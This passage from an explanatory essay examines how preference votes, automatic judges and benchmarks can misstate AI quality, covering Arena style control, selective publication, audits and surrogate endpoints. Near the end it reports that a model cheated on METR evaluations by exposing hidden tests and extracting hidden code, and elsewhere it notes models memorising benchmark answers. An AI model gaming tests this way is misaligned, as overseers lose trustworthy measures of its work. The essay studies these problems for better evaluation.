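Here $\gamma$ measures how much voters favour the longer answer. Because $z$ is relative, 20 extra tokens matter more when both answers are short. For example, $z$ is 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, but 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500.

After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place. Length had by far the largest effect of the four features.

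Suppose chatbot V beats chatbot T in 60 per cent of votes, a lead of 0.41 on the Bradley–Terry scale, and V's answers are twice as long as T's. If $\gamma$ is 1.5, length accounts for 0.5 points in V's favour under the formula. That is more than V's whole lead, so T ranks higher after the adjustment, and V's predicted share of votes at equal length is 48 per cent.

However, V's answers may be longer partly because they are more complete. If 0.3 of those 0.5 points reflected completeness, a fair adjustment would remove only 0.2 points, and V would still win 55 per cent of votes. Style control would then have reversed the ranking by removing credit for real quality. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that a step-by-step explanation can make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. They suggest randomised trials to separate the two effects.

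Style control can also remove too little, because it adjusts only for the features in the formula. A model could still gain votes through a confident tone or citations that don't support its claims. The adjusted ranking shows which models depend on length and formatting, but it doesn't measure correctness.

### Testing many versions and publishing one

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under codenames. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue that this distorts the ranking, because a developer can test many versions and publish only the best score. They found that Meta tested 27 private versions on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025, and Google tested 10. Meta tested another 16 on the leaderboard for models that work with images.

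The best score among several versions will be too high even if all the versions are equally good. If 27 identical versions each have a score with a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points above the true score they share.

Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

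Arena replied that the confidence intervals for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was within the expected noise. That is correct, but it does not answer the objection, because a developer who publishes only the best score benefits from this noise.

Arena's criticism of the study's simulations is stronger. The paper's summary says that testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, but its main text says 20 versions raised it by about 50. Arena points out that the gain depends on how much the simulated versions vary, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. In Arena's own analysis, the gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes and disappears as new votes arrive.

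A rough calculation supports Arena's figure. With 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6.3 points. The highest of 50 such scores would on average be 14 points too high. That error is far less than 100 points, but even an 11-point gain would have brought the fifteenth model in the November 2026 software ranking level with the sixth.

Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. New votes remove the part of the gain that is due to luck, but not the part that comes from choosing a version voters actually prefer. Arena considers the latter a benefit because it helps developers find their best models. That is true if the preferred version does its job better. If the versions differ mainly in tone and length, the developer is doing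 best-of-n sampling with whole models, and the winner may only look better.

The two sides also disagree about who can test models privately. Singh and colleagues saw no private models from academic labs and concluded that Arena had told only some developers about the option. Arena says its policy has been public since March 2024 and that any developer can submit as many versions as the site has room for. It also says it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, and they say its private versions on the main leaderboard were part of their experiment. Arena has an interest in the dispute too, since it sells evaluations to AI developers.

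Part of the disagreement is over what counts as an open model. Arena objects that the paper puts the share of open models at 8.8 per cent when the correct figure is 40.9 per cent. But the paper's figure, 8.9 per cent, covers only fully open-source models. The paper lists another 29.7 per cent as open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, for a total of 38.6 per cent.

Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena publish every score, including those of private versions. Arena's FAQ still says that a codenamed model gets a public score only if it meets Arena's requirements and the developer's criteria for release.

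### The Llama 4 episode

In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the leaderboard. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that this confused users, who had found it worse than some lower-ranked models. The version on the leaderboard was not the one Meta had released. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, added the released version to the site and updated its policies.

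Mark Zuckerberg later said in a podcast interview, which Willison also quotes, that the released version had no such tuning and was therefore "further down" the leaderboard. The released version ranked 255th for software and IT prompts in November 2026, but many newer models had overtaken it by then, so this rank doesn't show how much the tuning helped.

The customised version did well even against some later models. It came ninth in a sample ranking in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, based on votes the site released in July 2025. By Arena's method for calculating ranges, its true rank could have been from fourth to tenth or lower.

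Surge AI, a company that sells human-labelled data, reports that the customised model answered the question "what time is it?" with bullet points, bold text and emojis but didn't give the time. The company also disagreed with 52 per cent of the 500 Arena votes it examined. If every vote picked a winner, random voting would produce about the same rate of disagreement. However, Surge AI competes with Arena for developers' money, and the experts in the Search Arena study agreed with users much more often.

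Meta's customised version shows that a developer can tune one model to rank highly and give users a different one. The ranks alone don't show which version was more accurate.

### Refusals and safety

Votes are a particularly poor measure of whether a model refuses harmful requests when it should. The person who made the request casts the vote and may prefer the model that complied, and the people its answer might harm have no vote.

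Crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study, participants in PRISM and users of Meta's chatbot all responded less favourably to refusals, though the size of this effect may differ on Arena.

The penalty would probably have only a small effect on a model's rank. Suppose 2 per cent of prompts are harmful, and a model that refuses them loses 80 per cent of those votes but wins half of all the others. Its overall win rate would be 49.4 per cent, which lowers its score by about four points. In the November software ranking, losing four points would have put the first model level with the third. A developer that cares about its rank therefore has a slight incentive to make its model comply. A high rank is also almost no evidence of safety, because 98 per cent of the votes in this example are on harmless prompts.

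Arena now measures some safety problems without relying on votes. In October 2026, it introduced an Alignment Index based on sessions in which AI agents carry out tasks for users. The index covers unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion. It followed Agent Arena, a leaderboard launched in June that uses signs such as file downloads, retries and users' disapproval.

Measures based on behaviour can be misleading too. Agent Arena's original score for steerability counted only how often a model fixed a mistake after a user had corrected it. An agent that made 100 mistakes and fixed 80 would have scored better than one that made 10 and fixed 7, even though the first left 20 mistakes unfixed and the second left 3. In September 2026, Arena changed the score to cover every turn it could judge, so that getting something right the first time also counts.

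### What blind votes do well

Votes are useful for judging responses to requests that have no answer key, such as a wedding toast. Arena's voters judge answers to their own prompts, and hiding the models' names limits the effect of advertising on the votes. Singh and colleagues accept that Arena became popular partly because multiple-choice tests did not reflect how people use chatbots.

New prompts also make it harder for a model to succeed by memorising answers, but training on many past prompts can still give it an advantage. LMArena, as the site then called itself, therefore went too far when it said that developers could not plan for its prompts because about 70 per cent of them were fresh each month.

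Singh and colleagues tested whether AI models gain a similar advantage. They trained versions of a model on the same amount of data but varied how much of it came from Arena. Raising that share from zero to 70 per cent increased the model's win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena prompts, but brought only limited benefits on other tasks.

Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the result doesn't show that people would have liked the answers better. This objection is fair. Singh and colleagues report that ArenaHard scores have a 98.6 per cent correlation with Arena's, but a high correlation across existing models doesn't guarantee that the two will agree about a model trained to do well on one of them.

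### Do automatic judges reward substance?

Developers use automatic judges like the one in ArenaHard because collecting votes from people is slow. The correlation with Arena suggests that these judges can predict which models people will prefer. Showing that they can also identify models with more knowledge or safer behavior requires separate evidence.

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) built SOS-Bench, a large collection of standard tests, to compare automatic judges' preferences with measures of world knowledge, safety and instruction-following. They found that the preferences did not correlate with any of the three, and that the judges gave more weight to style than to factual accuracy or safety.

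A developer who improved a model's score with such a judge would therefore have little reason to think the model had become more knowledgeable or safer. A judge might still usually spot an error when two answers are otherwise alike, but rank whole models mainly by style if style differs more between them. Judges have improved since this study, although a more recent study found a similar weakness.

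### Problems that users notice and judges miss

Users often point out a chatbot's mistakes in their next message. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tested whether these complaints help a model improve its answer. In an earlier study, a reward model gave higher scores to new answers written without the feedback, which suggested that the complaints did not help.

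The researchers took 1,000 complaints from real conversations and had two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, rewrite each answer twice, once with the complaint and once without it. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each rewrite had fixed the problem. Separately, it acted as a judge and chose the better of the two rewrites without seeing the complaint.

They also ran the experiment with 2,000 answers in which they had planted an error, for example by swapping cause and effect or deleting a crucial detail. In these cases, a language model wrote the complaints.

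| Answers and rewriting model | Problem fixed, with / without feedback | Judge preferred, with / without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Real complaints, Gemini 3 Flash | 89% / 70% | 33% / 55% |
| Real complaints, Qwen3-8B | 53% / 26% | 35% / 52% |
| Planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 96% / 86% | 27% / 38% |
| Planted errors, Qwen3-8B | 81% / 49% | 51% / 34% |

Feedback helped both models fix more problems, but the judge preferred the rewrites made without it in three of the four comparisons. The exception was Qwen3-8B with planted errors.

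These preferences are not necessarily mistakes, because when both rewrites fix the problem, the one written without feedback may be better in other ways. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore looked at cases where only the rewrite with feedback fixed the problem. For Gemini 3 Flash, the judge chose that rewrite in 55 per cent of the cases with planted errors and 34 per cent of those with real complaints.

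The figure for planted errors is more reliable than the one for real complaints. A person who checked whether the problems had been fixed agreed well with the model on planted errors (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81) but much less on real complaints (0.24). Some of the judge's apparent mistakes on real complaints may therefore come from errors in deciding which rewrite had fixed the problem. The researchers could not check the judge's preferences against people's because the annotators found the long, technical answers too hard to compare.

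The judge could detect the planted errors when the answers had few other differences. It chose the original answer over a slightly altered version containing the errors at least 96 per cent of the time. Rewriting introduces many other differences. Rewrites made without feedback contained more changes of style, while those made with feedback contained more changes of substance, so the judge may have favoured better style over corrected errors.

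The errors that remained after a rewrite may also have been harder to notice. To test this, the researchers had Gemini 3 Flash judge Qwen3-8B's rewrites. Gemini chose the corrected answer 88 per cent of the time when it had been able to fix the same error without feedback, but 72 per cent when it had needed feedback. A model seems to be a worse judge of problems it can't solve unaided, which are the cases where a user's complaint is most useful.

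Even a complaint with almost no detail helped Qwen3-8B correct planted errors. It fixed 49 per cent of the answers without feedback, about 60 per cent when told only that the answer was wrong (roughly what a thumbs-down conveys), and 81 per cent when the complaint explained the solution. But these complaints were always justified, while real users sometimes reject correct answers.

The researchers left out real complaints that applied to only one user, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan. They would probably have left out the tenant's complaint that her contract requires two months' notice, although an automatic judge could not have had this information unless she had provided it.

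## How can ratings be checked or supplemented?

Hindsight feedback, corrective training pairs and style control can each remove some of the bias in ratings, but a developer still has to find out how much remains. To do this, the developer can have experts thoroughly check a small random sample of answers, then use their findings to correct the overall rating.

### Correcting ratings with an audit

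Suppose users approve 80 per cent of 10,000 answers. Experts check a random 200 of them and find 32 wrong answers that users had approved and 8 correct ones that users had rejected. Approval overstates correctness by 24 answers in 200, or 12 percentage points, so the company should estimate that 68 per cent of the answers are correct. In general,

$$\text{estimated share correct} = \hat{p} - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(h_j - y_j)$$

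Here $\hat{p}$ is the approval rate over all rated answers and $m is the number checked. For each checked answer, $h_j$ is 1 if the user approved it and $y_j$ is 1 if it was correct. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) uses it to correct scores from automatic judges, and the arithmetic is the same for user ratings.

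With $n$ ratings in total, the variance of the estimate is about

$$\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{\text{variance of }(h - y)}{m}$$

In the example, the 95 per cent margin of error is 6 points, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. Collecting a million ratings instead of 10,000 would hardly change the margin, but checking 800 answers instead of 200 would halve it.

The ratings narrow the margin only slightly here. If the company had used only the 200 checked answers, the margin would have been 6.5 points. The ratings help more when users make fewer mistakes. If users had wrongly approved 8 of the 200 answers and wrongly rejected 2, the margin would be 3.2 points with the ratings and 5.8 without them.

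*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites a finding that, in very small audits, the correction sometimes does worse than the checked answers alone. The software it presents requires at least 15 checked answers. Even 15 would leave a margin of about 22 points in this example.

The sample must also come from all the answers the company wants to assess. If experts check only answers that users rated, the estimate covers only those, which may be under 1 per cent of the total.

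### Measuring the bias again after a change

Suppose the company now trains the chatbot on its ratings, and approval rises from 80 to 88 per cent. If the company subtracts the earlier 12-point gap between approval and accuracy, it will conclude that 76 per cent of the answers are correct. But if training only made the errors harder to notice, 68 per cent are still correct, and approval now overstates accuracy by 20 points.

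A shift of this size is plausible. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, approval rose by 6 to 14 points after training while correctness barely changed. A correction measured before training would have been too small by about the same amount.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested whether a correction to an automatic judge's scores for one chatbot also works for others. They fitted the correction on one system and applied it to four others, using 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. It worked for a near-copy, a premium model and a version with different instructions, but failed for a deliberately unhelpful chatbot, whose answers still scored too high. Checking a small sample of answers from each system was enough to reveal this, and they recommend doing so for every new version, group of users or period. However, their "true" scores came from GPT-5, not from people,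 and they did not test a chatbot trained to get high scores from the judge.

A developer that uses an automatic judge also has to repeat the audit when the judge changes. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) describes an experiment that kept the answers the same and varied only the examples in the judge's instructions. When most of the examples showed accepted answers, the judge's acceptance rate rose to 29.5 points above the human consensus on one benchmark and 19.5 points above it on another. Examples that mostly showed rejections did not have this effect. The experiment used only one judge, but balancing accepted and rejected examples is an easy precaution.

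### Lessons from surrogate endpoints

Medical researchers often use a surrogate endpoint, an early or easily measured result such as blood pressure, in place of an outcome such as heart attacks. In *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* (2020), DeMets, Psaty and Fleming give two conditions for doing this. The first is that the surrogate correlates strongly with the outcome. The second, which often isn't met, is that a treatment's effect on the surrogate fully captures its net effect on the outcome.

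The best-known failure involved drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. According to DeMets and colleagues, hundreds of thousands of patients a year received them because the drugs improved the heartbeat. A trial then compared the drugs with a placebo in 1,498 patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that the researchers stopped the trial early, after an average of ten months per patient, because the risk of death was 2.5 times as high on the drugs as on the placebo.

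Even a measure that correlates perfectly with an outcome can be a poor substitute for it, as *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) shows with a simple graph. Suppose that on every topic, a chatbot's share of correct answers is exactly 0.9 times its approval rate in the old version and 0.7 times in the new one. Approval then predicts perfectly which topics each version handles best. But if approval rises from 70 to 80 per cent with the new version, correctness falls from 63 to 56 per cent.

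Some surrogate measures, such as blood pressure, do work. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* cites evidence from 123 drug trials with 613,815 participants that the more a drug lowered blood pressure, the more it reduced strokes, heart failure and deaths.

DeMets and colleagues warn that a surrogate that works for one class of drugs may fail for another. Statins lower both cholesterol and the rate of heart disease, but one form of hormone therapy lowers cholesterol and increases heart disease. A developer should be just as careful about assuming that ratings that measured quality well for shorter answers will also do so for a new personality.

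In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), Schultzberg, a researcher at Spotify, examines when offline tests can replace A/B tests for changes to AI products. He uses past changes to check whether a change's effect on an offline test predicts its effect on users in an A/B test. In his worked example, the two effects have a correlation of 0.77, and the company accepts at most a 10 per cent chance of being wrong about whether a change helps. It could then release 14 per cent of changes and reject 6 per cent based on the offline test alone, but it would still need an A/B test for the other 80 per cent.

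The offline test can also get the direction of a change wrong if its error rates differ between the two versions. Suppose the old version gives good answers 63 per cent of the time and the new one 65 per cent. An automatic judge passes 5 per cent of the bad answers from either version, but 90 per cent of the old version's good answers and only 87 per cent of the new one's. The pass rate then falls from 58.55 to 58.30 per cent, a loss of 0.25 points, even though the share of good answers rose by 2 points.

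Medicine also has a precedent for checking products after release. In the United States, regulators can approve drugs for serious diseases based on a promising surrogate, but *Premarket Pivotal Trial End Points and Postmarketing Requirements for FDA Breakthrough Therapies* explains that manufacturers must then run trials to confirm the benefit. *Survival and Surrogate Biomarkers in Interventional Oncology Trials* notes that some of these trials failed to confirm that patients lived longer, or contradicted it. Schultzberg recommends something similar for AI: a company that releases changes without A/B tests should still run experiments on a random fraction of them, because otherwise it no longer learns whether its changes helped.

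An A/B test that counts clicks or thumbs-up may reproduce the bias the company wanted to check. In Schultzberg's example of a customer-service chatbot, a better measure is whether the problem was solved without a human taking over or the customer coming back within seven days.

### Experts, rubrics, critiques and tests

An audit needs a better check than the ratings themselves. The main options have different weaknesses.

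| Check | What it can cover | Cost | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert raters | Facts, reasoning and hidden faults in their field | High for every answer | The user's circumstances, and faults that take a long time to find |
| Written rubrics | Whatever the criteria list | Moderate to write, low if a language model applies them | Anything the criteria leave out |
| Raters helped by AI critiques | Faults that the AI points out and the rater can confirm | The rater's time and some computing | Faults that the AI overlooks too |
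| Automatic tests | Whether the output passes fixed checks | High to build, low to run | Faults outside the tests, and correct answers in an unexpected form |

Expert reviewers can miss many flaws. In 2024, OpenAI hired software engineers to improve SWE-bench, a set of programming problems with automatic tests. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that had passed the first review, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent. Flaws were easier to find the second time because the engineers reviewed only problems that a strong model had often failed to solve.

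A rubric can give precise scores for something other than what the developer wants to predict. Schultzberg had a language model score news headlines on one written criterion, how clearly they told readers what they would get. He then compared 183 pairs of headlines that the website Upworthy had tested on real readers. The scores contained little noise, but the difference in clarity explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in the effect on clicks. The rubric may still be useful, because a clear headline may serve readers better even if fewer of them click. A developer would have to decide whether it cares about serving readers better or getting more clicks.

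AI critiques can help raters notice more errors. In the earlier example, half of the answers are wrong and raters catch 60 per cent of the errors, so they approve 70 per cent of answers. If an AI points out half of the errors that raters missed and the raters confirm them all, approval falls to 60 per cent, closer to the 50 per cent of answers that are correct. But if raters trust the AI too much, they will also reject correct answers that it criticises.

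How much AI assistance helps human raters depends on whether the AI can find errors that they miss. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash was worse at recognising a corrected answer when it could not have fixed the error on its own, which is a reason for caution. However, they tested the model as a judge, not as a helper for raters.

OpenAI combined AI and human checking in another part of its audit, which looked for signs that models had seen the SWE-bench problems in training. GPT-5 questioned three other models about each problem, a judge model labelled their replies, and people reviewed the strongest cases. All three models could recite details of some problems or their solutions. Automation saved people the work of questioning three models about 500 problems, but the reviewers never saw the cases that the judge model missed.

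### When the tests are wrong

Tone and flattery don't affect the results of automatic tests, but these results are also proxies for quality. In SWE-bench, a model reads a report of a bug or missing feature in a real software project and changes the code. It passes if the new code passes hidden tests, which mostly come from the project's own solution.

OpenAI found that 35.5 per cent of the 138 problems had tests so narrow that they rejected working solutions. One test required a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned. Another 18.8 per cent of the problems had tests that checked for features the description did not ask for.

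The 59.4 per cent applies only to problems that models often failed, but that is still about 82 of the 500 problems in the full set. If no model could solve any of these fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84 per cent. The best models had reached 80.9 per cent, so little room was left to measure progress. Memory also allowed models to pass tests that they should have failed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning showed that it knew about a later change to the software.

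Flawed tests therefore lowered the scores and memorised solutions raised them, and the total did not show the size of either effect. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro. The leading models' pass rate on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, and OpenAI then audited that benchmark too.

A model can also pass a test by cheating. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any other public model it had evaluated with its standard setup. In some tasks, the model's intermediate submissions contained code to reveal the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

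| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure is reasonable for measuring whether the model does the work it is asked to do, but it may understate ability, since a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest tasks. Counting them as successes rewards the model for getting around the test, much as a user's thumbs-up can reward a chatbot for hiding an error.

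Independent testers can also depend on the companies they test. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says that this did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions that relied on confidential information.

### Questions without a correct answer

Alexander and Kling use a survey-based method from stated-preference economics to test whether an adviser's answers change when, and only when, they should. They apply it to questions such as whether a policy is worth its cost, for which no expert or test can supply the right answer.

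Alexander and Kling asked six models to advise a household on whether to vote for cleaner water at a given annual tax. The survey combined nine versions of the policy with ten tax levels and three household incomes. They ran each model ten times on every combination, for a total of 16,200 votes, and then checked several predictions.

- Support should fall as the tax rises. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes all 600 times in the first round, even when a household earning $75,000 would pay $3,000 a year. Support from Claude Sonnet 5 fell to zero at that price.
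- A larger benefit should be worth at least as much as a smaller one that it includes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o failed this test in five of eight comparisons, valuing clean water in a whole region below clean water in the local area within it.
- Different ways of asking should give similar values. When Alexander and Kling asked for the highest acceptable tax, Haiku's typical answers were between $575 and $1,650, although it had voted yes at $3,000.

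These tests can show that advice is bad without anyone knowing what good advice would be. An adviser who recommends paying less for more clean water is wrong, whatever clean water is worth. But a model could pass by following a rule of thumb, such as always recommending a fixed share of income. Even the two newest models, which did best on the tests, gave values about four and six times as high as people did in the original survey. Alexander and Kling always listed "no" before "yes", so they cannot rule out that some models simply favoured one of the options.

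A company could test its ratings in the same way, though Alexander and Kling did not do this. It could check whether ratings fall when it deletes an essential warning from some answers, or whether they stay the same when it adds padding. It could also check whether thumbs ratings and choices between two answers favour the same version. Ratings that fail such tests are poor evidence of quality, even for questions such as how to word a condolence letter.

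Economists also ask whether a survey rewards honest answers and whether people believe their answers matter. Alexander and Kling connect the first question to sycophancy in AI and the second to whether a model behaves differently when it thinks the stakes are real. They have not yet tested either idea.

### Who decides what counts as good?

All these checks require someone to decide what a good answer is. There is a strong case for leaving much of that decision to users, because they know what they are trying to achieve and which tone they like. An expert who overruled them on these points would only be substituting her own taste. Patients' views carry similar weight in medicine, where DeMets and colleagues count how a patient feels as a real outcome, alongside how well she functions and whether she survives.

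Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that AI systems should not serve preferences alone. They accept that preferences work well enough for narrow decisions such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people usually know how to weigh price against quality or time against comfort. They object to relying on preferences alone for assistants that help with almost anything.

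One objection is that a single score leaves out the reasons and values behind people's preferences. A user who prefers a gentle answer may value kindness, or she may not have noticed that it avoided the problem. She may also not have decided how much honesty she would give up for kindness, but choosing between two answers forces her to act as if she had. People's preferences also change as they learn and reflect, so a system that serves their current preferences may go against their later ones.

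Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out a problem that would remain even if every rating were accurate. A system that tries to earn high rewards across many requests has an incentive to influence which requests it gets. It might steer users towards tasks that are easy to do well. Each answer would then deserve its rating, but users would get less help with what they most need.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should be aligned with standards suited to their role, such as those of a good assistant, rather than with people's preferences. Everyone with a stake in a system would negotiate its standards, which would protect people who are affected by an answer but don't rate it. But people disagree about what a good assistant would do, and whoever writes the standards may favour their own preferences. The researchers describe their paper as a critical review and a research agenda,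 not a decisive argument.

The two positions often agree. The tenant is the best judge of whether her letter sounds like her, and neither side would treat her thumbs-up as evidence that the letter gets the notice period right. They differ more if she asks the chatbot to invent a leak so she can leave early. She might be delighted with the letter and never regret it, but a good assistant would refuse to write it because it would affect the landlord too.
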